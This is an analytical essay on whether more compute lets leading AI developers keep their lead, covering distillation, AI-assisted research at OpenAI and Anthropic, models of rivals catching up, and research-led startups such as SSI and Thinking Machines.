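In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger one. The weaker model does not have to find good answers by trial and error, so its developer can reach a given level of ability with less compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Epoch AI converts to about 100 billion tokens, while distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models took only about 4 billion tokens.

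The table shows how well those smaller models, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, performed compared with R1. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. Active parameters are the ones a model uses to process each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
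| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has less than a fifth of R1's active parameters. It scores only 4.5 points lower than R1 on MATH, but 22 points lower on GPQA. Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would earn 25 percent, and the smallest model's score is not far above that.

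Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute (the compute for the first stage of training) needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. These figures differ so much that neither is a reliable estimate of how much compute distillation saves for general ability.

There is less evidence on how much distillation helps with general ability. Olmo 3, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other techniques, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini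 models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. The savings were in training data for Olmo 3 and in parameters for the mini models, so the two cases don't give a single estimate of the compute saved.

Epoch AI concludes that distillation can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but probably cannot close it. If distillation saved the full sixfold in compute, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 1.7-fold.

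More recent results fit this conclusion reasonably well. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points. At 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to having about 3.4 times less compute. If the developers of the open-weight models have a tenth of the leaders' compute, the difference in budget alone would produce a 15-point gap, and copying, distillation and their own discoveries have together closed a little under half of it. Some of these developers probably have more than a tenth, in which case these methods have closed less.

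A leader can make distillation harder. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Claude Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about distillation and gives weaker answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. Competitors could presumably still train on its answers to other prompts. Keeping the best model private would protect it better, but the developer would lose sales.

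Distillation also does not remove the need for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, points out that to reason well across many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error on a large scale. A developer with little compute therefore still has to spend compute on this training.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A developer's own models may add to its lead. Researchers use the best available model to write code, run experiments and find faults. Their work produces better algorithms, which yield a stronger model from the same training compute, and that model helps with the next round of research. A company with more chips can run more copies of the model, so its lead could grow even if the ratio of its compute to a rival's stayed the same. In April Epoch AI thought these gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing",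 and expected them to become more important within a few years.

OpenAI's researchers already use a great deal of such help. By mid-August 2026, their agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the researchers' working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, and $150,000 is within Epoch AI's estimated range for a junior researcher's annual pay at DeepSeek. OpenAI's costs are presumably below its list prices, but a developer with little compute would struggle to match this support.

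Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's research its models do. The index runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 a model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

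The index is weak evidence of how much faster research has become. Developers have no standard method for this kind of measurement, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The index also measures who does the work, not how long it takes. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 35 percent faster. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people have to check its work.

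#### How much faster research has become

Surveys of staff give the highest estimates. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity in April 2026, and by October some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Previous METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

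Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how coding agents affect researchers' output. The company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents more than doubled researchers' output under all of Kwa's economic models. But AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

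According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic still did not believe in August that AI had doubled the pace of its research, though it considered the work significantly faster. In November METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR compared the growth in capability since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and did not think that growth in compute explained it.

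METR's estimate is better evidence than the surveys because it rests on the abilities of the resulting models, including some that Anthropic had not released. It may still be too high, because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check and progress during the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But the estimate weakens Todd's earlier judgement, made in May in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that researchers had become noticeably more productive but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

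#### Whether the process could sustain itself

If AI helped research enough, progress would keep accelerating without additional people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help this would take by multiplying three quantities:

1. The growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort when models improve by one ECI point. Its value is unknown, so call it *x*.
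3. The number of ECI points gained for each unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. They estimate this at about 6.5, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × *x* × 6.5 is greater than 1, so each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

The actual figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, each point has added about 9 percent, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold an overestimate, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4 percent per point. They also think the benefit of each point is rising, so the calculation does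 not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

#### Whether the leader gains more than its rivals

A lead can grow without self-sustaining acceleration if AI helps the leader's researchers more than its rivals' researchers. If each point of advantage in the models they use raised productivity by 9 percent, an 8-point advantage would make the leader's researchers twice as productive. At 4 percent per point, they would be about 40 percent more productive. But rivals can also rent the leader's released models. The leader's remaining advantages are its unreleased models, any abilities it withholds from customers, and the number of agents it can run.

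Leaders also try to stop rivals from learning how to speed up their research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that the company removed so much from METR's report because the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

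The need for human help and review still limits what agents can do. At OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. Agents may produce many more ideas, but researchers still need chips to test them, which would favour the developer with the largest compute budget.

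### If compute buys much less

Epoch AI describes its own evidence as "pretty limited" and does not rule out that a large breakthrough could let a compute-poor developer compete at the frontier. It thinks American export controls make it unlikely that Chinese companies will close much of the compute gap in the next two or three years, but it is less sure about the longer term, when China may produce more advanced chips of its own. The blogger scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that benchmark results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 have made the American lead less clear.

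A more basic weakness is that a compute advantage matters only while more compute still improves results. If a tenfold increase in training compute added 5 ECI points instead of 15, a developer with ten times the compute of its rivals would lead by about as much as Anthropic led the best model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Copying and distillation would reduce that lead further. If returns fell only for larger models, the leader could put its spare chips into experiments and reinforcement learning, and the argument would mostly hold. It would fail if the returns to those uses fell too.

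The argument is stronger if the stall comes from a shortage of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* reaches *T*. If compute then stops growing, capability stays at *T*². A developer with ten times a rival's compute would end up with a hundredfold advantage on this scale, which the rival could not overcome with better algorithms alone.

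The relationship may be much less favourable to the leader. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, all developers would have more reason to look for methods that need less of it, as those with little compute have done for years.

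## The view that rivals would catch up and no one would lead for long

Methods that need less compute could help followers catch up even if the leader adopted them too. Under diminishing returns, a company that already has a lot of effective compute gains little from another tenfold increase, while a rival with much less still gains a lot. To keep the same advantage in model quality, the leader would have to keep multiplying its advantage in compute, which it might be unable to do in a stall.

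*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by the MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), gives the fullest version of this argument. It calls models from developers with small, fixed budgets "meek" and calculates how far they fall behind the best ones. Members of the same group limited the conclusion in a July 2026 follow-up, because whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability.

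### The convergence model

The calculation starts from a scaling law for loss, the technical name for a model's error in predicting text:

L = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The rest is reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in C cuts it by about 30 percent.

Effective compute, C, grows for both developers because chips and algorithms improve. Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer keeps spending $1,000 on each model, so its effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

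Suppose both start with 10²⁰ FLOP, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues assume $1,000 buys. After t years, the gap in loss is:

0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The table gives the results of this arithmetic.

| Year | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
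| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 10, if the leader's spending stops growing after year 5 | 580 | 0.102 | 0.038 | 0.064 |

The gap in loss widens at first because the leader's loss falls faster. It then narrows because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The gap peaks after about 3.3 years (ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)). In year ten the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is less than half its peak size.

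The starting budget does not appear in the formula for the peak, so a richer follower waits just as long, counting from the year when its budget was enough to train the best model in the world. For the budget of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, the peak falls in the early to middle 2020s. The result depends more on the scaling law. With an older estimate, in which loss falls much more slowly as compute grows, the peak comes after about ten years.

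A stall in the leader's spending makes little difference to how far rivals catch up, because the leader was already getting very little for its money. Between years five and ten, the gap falls from 0.185 to 0.088 without a stall and to 0.064 with one.

A gap of 0.09 is small but not negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap peaks and 30 tokens, roughly one sentence, in year ten, although a real reader would need far more.

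Customers with fixed budgets catch up faster than developers with fixed budgets. The price of running a model of a given quality falls at least ninefold a year, so the same budget can run a model about nine times larger a year later. Under the scaling law, that corresponds to 81 times as much training compute, while the leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold. Customers can soon afford the best model on sale, but they can't buy anything better. This gives more people access to good models without increasing the number of developers who can train them.

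### Two rivals at the frontier

A developer with $1,000 is not a contender for the lead, so a more relevant comparison is between a large company and one that spends a tenth as much. Under the same scaling law, the smaller company's reducible loss is always 1.43 times the larger company's. If the larger company has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and the smaller one has 10²⁵, their reducible losses are 0.100 and 0.143, a gap of 0.043.

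If both companies keep growing 14-fold a year, the gap between them halves every 1.7 years. If both stop raising their spending but still benefit from better chips and algorithms, it halves every 3.3 years. A stall that hits both therefore slows the catch-up, because the gap closes only while both are improving.

The lead also grows when measured in months. When effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rival needs 10.5 months to reach the leader's present level. At 3.9-fold growth, it needs 20 months. The leader's advantage in quality would keep shrinking, but customers would wait almost twice as long for the rival to match the leader's present quality.

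A rival does much better if only the leader stops increasing its spending. If the rival kept multiplying its own spending by 3.6 a year, it would match the leader's budget in 1.8 years. The leader alone could stop if it ran into the long lead times of the very largest data centres, or if its investors refused to fund another tenfold increase while a smaller company's next increase was still affordable. A general shortage of chips would stop both the leader and the rival.

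### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Loss has a minimum and test scores have a maximum, so models that keep improving must eventually have similar results on both. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 2.2. At that rate, the same increase in compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 69, a score of 90 to 95, and a score of 99 to 99.5. A given advantage in compute therefore produces a smaller gap in scores as models approach the maximum.

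In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) ask when a gap closes in this way. They imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants everything up to that point to be correct. The agent's success rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so in time she will hardly notice the difference between the best model and a cheap one. The other wants to give the agent the longest task it can complete at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no ceiling, so he will always benefit from the better model.

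Both engineers may be looking at the same change in the model. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps and another in 2 percent. Their error rates are only one point apart, but the longest task the first model finishes half the time is about 69 steps, compared with about 34 for the second. If both halve their error rates, the gap in error rates shrinks to half a point while the gap in task length doubles.

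#### Where the boundary lies

Suppose two developers start with effective compute C₀, and the follower's grows by a factor of *a* each year while the leader's grows by a larger factor *b*. After *t* years, the gap between them on a measure *P* is *P*(*b*^t·C₀) − *P*(*a*^t·C₀), and it closes if this difference approaches zero as *t* grows. The gap always closes on a bounded measure, because both developers approach the same ceiling. On an unbounded measure that grows smoothly, it closes only if *P*(C) / log log C approaches zero as C grows.

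The function log log C grows extremely slowly, because a developer has to square its compute to raise it by a fixed amount. If a measure rises at the same rate as log log C, the gap stays constant, and if it rises faster, the gap keeps growing. As training compute increases, measures without a ceiling usually rise much faster than log log C. The table compares three kinds of measure. Its last column is calculated on the assumption that both developers' effective compute grows at the same rate after the stall.

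| Measure | Effect of more compute | Gap while the leader's spending outgrows the follower's | Gap after the leader's spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | Score approaches a ceiling | Rises, then closes | Closes |
| Any measure linear in log compute | Equal gain from each tenfold increase | Keeps growing | Freezes |
| Length of task completed | Length grows by a fixed multiple with each tenfold increase | Keeps growing, faster each year | Ratio freezes, but the difference in hours keeps growing |

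In the $1,000 example, the leader had 580 times the follower's compute in year five, a lead of 2.76 tenfold steps. Without a stall, that lead would double to 5.53 steps by year ten. If the leader's spending stops growing, the lead stays at 2.76 steps. On a measure linear in log compute, the follower never gets closer, even though the gap in loss falls by about two thirds between years five and ten.

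If the ECI rises by 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 points behind both before and after the stall. The gap would shrink if returns fell at the top of the scale, because the leader's next tenfold increase would add fewer points than the rival's. The catch-up view is therefore strongest if scaling stalls because returns fall, and much weaker if it stalls because everyone runs short of chips or money.

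#### The same trend measured two ways

Fogelson and colleagues apply their argument to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They assume that the best models double their horizon every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget matched GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since improved 55 percent as fast. By their formula, the best model would have a horizon of about 11 hours in March 2027, and the fixed-budget developer's model would have one of about 1.3 hours. On one-hour tasks, the best model would succeed 89 percent of the time and the other model 56 percent.

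By March 2033 the best model would manage tasks of about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, and the cheaper one tasks of 67 hours. Both would succeed on one-hour tasks at least 97 percent of the time, so customers who need only those would have no reason to pay more for the leader's model. Anyone who wants to hand over a large project would still need it.

Fogelson and colleagues describe these figures as stylised estimates, and the best models have improved faster than the assumed trend. The 14,000-hour horizon comes from extending an exponential curve far beyond anything METR has measured. The comparison still shows that the same trend can close the gap on one measure while widening it on the other.

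Measures of safety can diverge in the same way. The share of tests in which a model behaves harmfully cannot fall below zero, so models may converge on zero. But a more capable model may do more damage each time it behaves harmfully. If harmful behaviour becomes half as common and three times as damaging, expected harm rises by half.

### Cheaper access and better performance

An earlier paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), helps explain why rivals can keep catching up without ever taking the lead. It starts from the falling cost of training. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

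"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of lower costs. Under the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance, including for the company with the largest budget. Suppose a new ability requires a certain level of performance. The largest spender reaches that level first and briefly has no competition. A medium-sized company reaches it after costs have fallen further, and eventually a private individual can afford it. By then the largest spender has moved on to newer abilities.

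In this account, no single advantage lasts, but the same company can keep gaining new ones. This ends only when the leader runs out of useful improvements to make. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. A product can also stop becoming more useful while its model is still improving. An application that only has to recognise a fixed list of spoken commands is no more useful with a model that understands rarer words.

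A stall would bring about this situation even if there were no ceiling. If the leader stopped finding new abilities, the access effect would continue, and the performance effect would give the leader little to sell that others lacked. But the leader could still keep customers through habit and contracts. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it harder for customers to switch to a rival with an equally good model.

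#### Contests in which a small edge is enough

A small advantage can still be worth a great deal when customers use AI against one another. A trading program that is slightly faster than its competitors can take most of the profit from a price difference. A law firm needs a better argument than the other side's, however good both are. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields even if their models are only marginally better.

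*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this kind of advantage in the game Hex. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. That is roughly what would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. If the same rule held for larger differences, a player with ten times the compute would win ten games out of eleven. The advantage would last as long as the ratio did, however strong the two players were.

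Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to the whole market for AI. Advantages in games can also shrink as players approach perfect play. In chess, the value of more compute depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so beating people no longer takes a supercomputer. More compute still helps against the best chess program.

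A small lead matters most when a government contract goes to the highest-scoring model. Even if two models were almost identical, the slightly better one would win every time if the test were precise enough. If the results were noisy, the weaker model would win some contracts, and more of them as the gap closed. After a stall, the leader could therefore keep nearly all the business in trading or litigation but lose much of it in translation or routine office work.

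### Who would gain

Developers of open-weight models would gain users first. A business that needs a fixed standard of work would have little reason to pay for a closed model once a free one met that standard. Open-weight developers already match the leaders' earlier scores after a fairly short delay, and on tasks where performance has a ceiling, that delay would matter less once the leader stopped improving.

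Smaller developers would also find it easier to produce models that are good enough. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of compute that had achieved a score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses. Between early 2023 and early 2025, that minimum fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Because the score is far below the frontier, the figures show how fast the compute needed for modest abilities falls, and are weaker evidence about the most advanced abilities. Pilz and colleagues expect small companies to specialise, and in 2023 they cited models for finance, programming and role-play that already beat GPT-4 in their own fields.

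Chinese developers would gain if the important measures have ceilings. Fogelson and colleagues argue that on such measures, American export controls on advanced chips only delay Chinese developers, provided that the chips and algorithms available in China keep improving at some steady rate. On measures without a ceiling, the controls could preserve an American lead indefinitely. The controls could therefore appear to work in some fields but not in others.

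The developers that spend the most on compute would have less reason to do so, because a developer can charge a lasting premium only for abilities that rivals cannot soon match. If customers paid mainly for tasks on which performance has a ceiling, revenue would stop growing with compute, and the leader would eventually buy less of it. The gap in compute would then shrink, and rivals would catch up even faster.

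People who want to misuse AI would gain too. Some abilities become dangerous once a model reaches a certain threshold, such as being able to help a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. Once a cheap model can do that, the leader's superiority offers little protection unless it helps with defence. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call the years before cheap models catch up a "governance window", during which regulators can concentrate on a few large companies. This period would still end if progress stalled at the top while cheaper models kept improving.

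### A fixed body of human text

The convergence model assumes that all developers train their models to predict the same body of human writing, so the models approach the same limit and end up close together. Reinforcement learning and computer-generated training data weaken this assumption, because a developer can keep setting its models new tasks, including ones no person has solved. A developer with more compute could then pursue a different goal instead of reaching the same one slightly earlier. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds in this case.

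This is a serious limitation now that reasoning models drive much of the progress. The convergence model may still apply if developers run out of useful tasks with checkable answers, because reinforcement learning would then reach a limit too.

Spending more compute on each answer may not protect the leader for long. Under one popular hypothesis, a developer that doubles its training compute can halve the compute used for each answer and get the same performance. The familiar diminishing returns would then apply to both. Fogelson and colleagues also cite an analysis by Toby Ord that found sharply diminishing returns to compute spent on each task when performance is measured by METR's time horizon, even though that measure has no ceiling.

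Two models with almost the same loss can also differ greatly in ability. Very few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for example, so learning to add hardly improves a model's average loss. The models might therefore differ on a rare skill that a customer needs.

### Shared progress

In the convergence model, the follower also receives every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does. Mertens and colleagues find some support for this. Improvements common to all developers made training about 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3 times a year, close to the model's figure of 2.8.

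The study also finds that some differences between companies persist despite shared progress. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to establish any advantage. The study leaves out reasoning models, and many of its compute figures for private models are outside guesses. It therefore provides little evidence about how much the current leaders keep to themselves.

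AI companies seem to share less than they used to, judging by what they publish. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy would delay followers, but on a measure with a maximum score, the gap would still close unless shared progress stopped completely.

#### Progress that needs scale

A larger problem is that some improvements save proportionally more compute in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested together cut compute needs by less than a factor of ten.

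Two changes accounted for most of the rest. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer. By extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage had reached about 350-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The other was a better balance between model size and training data, which gave a further 3.7-fold gain. For very small training runs, the total gain over a decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

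That would widen the gap in the worked example. A 20-fold gain over ten years is about 1.35-fold a year. If the follower's algorithms improved at that rate and the leader's improved 2.8-fold a year, the gap would peak at 0.41 instead of 0.20, and in year ten it would be 0.30 instead of 0.09. This is an extreme case, because the 20-fold figure applies to training runs about ten thousand times smaller than the follower's first one. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would lose much less, since it could use most of the same methods.

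The experiments were small, with at most about 29 million parameters per model, and the results for 2023 depend on extending the measured curves to vastly larger training runs. Not everyone agrees that algorithms were the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it may have come from better data, and warns that changing some assumptions could alter the estimates almost tenfold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Most of the progress in their results appears to come from data, although they call that reading naive. If data matters most, followers can catch up by using public collections such as UltraFineWeb, but not by using data that leaders buy or produce privately.

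#### Whether shared progress would survive a stall

The convergence model assumes that a stall stops the leader's spending and changes nothing else. But researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in a model of the time horizon and concludes that if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too. This result assumes that AI does not take over research and accelerate it without more chips.

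Followers may also depend on the leader's progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation. If that is right, cheap models improve partly because expensive ones do, and their progress would slow once distilling a stalled leader's models yielded no further gains.

These effects can remove most of the convergence. In the worked example, the gap falls from 0.185 in year five to 0.064 in year ten when only the leader's spending stops growing. If algorithms stopped improving at the same time and only chips got better, the gap in year ten would be 0.142. If chips stopped improving too, it would stay at 0.185.

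## The view that the best research ideas would decide

During a stall, followers catch up largely because better algorithms reach everyone, so a firm that found a much better method and kept it secret could pull ahead, even with less compute than its rivals. The best-known advocate of this view is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. He gave his reasons for this view on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*.

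### From scaling to research

Sutskever calls the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the first period, researchers tried many things to see what worked. In the second, they had a recipe, which companies liked because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Companies knew roughly what they would get from buying more chips and data, but couldn't know what the researchers they hired would discover. Nearly everyone followed the same recipe, and Sutskever thinks there are now "more companies than ideas". Text for pretraining is running out, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

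He thinks models mainly lack the ability to generalise, or apply what they have learned to new situations. He compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, while the other practises for 100 and also does well. The second will probably have the better career, but today's models are more like the first, because developers train them on every contest problem they can find. Developers may also choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would help explain why models do well on tests but still make simple mistakes at work.

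Sutskever discusses the value function as one improvement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A value function estimates the score along the way, so the model can learn to abandon a bad approach early. Patel replied that DeepSeek had suggested such estimates might be hard to learn. Sutskever expects them to work, but only to save compute, since developers could get the same results more slowly without them. Better generalisation would be a more basic change. He says he has ideas about how to achieve it but cannot discuss them freely.

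If scaling stalled because returns to compute fell, these two kinds of improvement would fare differently. Suppose a method makes training three times as efficient, which has the same effect as tripling compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ECI points, the method adds about 7. If returns fall to 5 points per tenfold increase, it adds only 2.4. Falling returns therefore reduce the value of both data centres and ordinary efficiency gains. A method that changes what compute can achieve would keep its value. Reasoning was such a method, as o1's lead over GPT-4.5 showed. If the stall came from a shortage of chips instead, both kinds of improvement would keep their value.

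According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He therefore does not predict a stall in benchmark scores, and the rise in the ECI during 2026 is not evidence against him. It is hard to say what result would count against his view, at least for some time, because he expects a system that learns as well as a person to take five to 20 years.

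### Why a small firm might get there first

Large developers have more to lose from an untested method. If it ruins a $1 billion training run, the company loses the money and several months of work, whereas a small firm might lose $10 million. Epoch AI accepts that this may make leaders cautious, while a shortage of compute pushes smaller developers to try risky ways of saving it. It cites two inventions by DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute.

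But a large developer can afford many more $10 million tests than a small firm can. A small firm has an advantage only if large ones neglect promising ideas. Sutskever thinks they do, because their researchers have to work on product features and many kinds of model at once. He also argues that adding AI agents as researchers would bring diminishing returns if they were copies of one another, because research benefits from people who think differently.

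### Firms that raised money on their researchers' names

Investors have put a lot of money into this idea. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research-led AI companies, or "neolabs", founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, less than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product.

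SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are two of the most prominent of these companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Its first investors backed it largely because of her reputation and that of the former OpenAI researchers who joined her, according to Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones*.

The table's figures for SSI come from Singh, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The figures for Thinking Machines come mainly from Exame's *Nvidia estuda aporte de US$ 2,5 bilhões na Thinking Machines* (2026), but the size of the planned funding round comes from *Thinking Machines Lab Миры Мурати ведёт переговоры о мегараунде инвестиций* (2026).

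| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Money raised | About $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia | More than $2 billion; in talks for another $5–6 billion in September 2026 |
| Valuation | About $32 billion | $12 billion in July 2025; at least $40 billion in the September talks |
| Staff | More than 50 | 140–169 |
| Products | None by late July 2026 | Tinker, a service for customising models, and Inkling, an open-weight model |
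| New compute | Ten times its previous capacity | At least one gigawatt, starting in early 2027 |

Thinking Machines has annual revenue of just over $100 million, so a valuation of $40 billion would be almost 400 times its sales. The company had sought a valuation of $50 billion, but those talks had collapsed by January 2026.

Outsiders have even less evidence about SSI, which had given no public demonstration in its first two years. Nvidia invested in July 2026 after gaining "rare access" to SSI's research. The investment is better evidence for that research than Sutskever's reputation alone, but Nvidia also sells SSI chips and benefits if it grows. In August one of SSI's investors said the company would launch its first model within days, but no public release seems to have followed.

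Neither company has shown that it can lead. Thinking Machines released Inkling with open weights in July (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*), so it cannot keep the model's design secret. It earns money from Inkling by charging customers for the compute they use to adapt it. The new models that Zvi discusses at the start of *AI #195* (November 2026) came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

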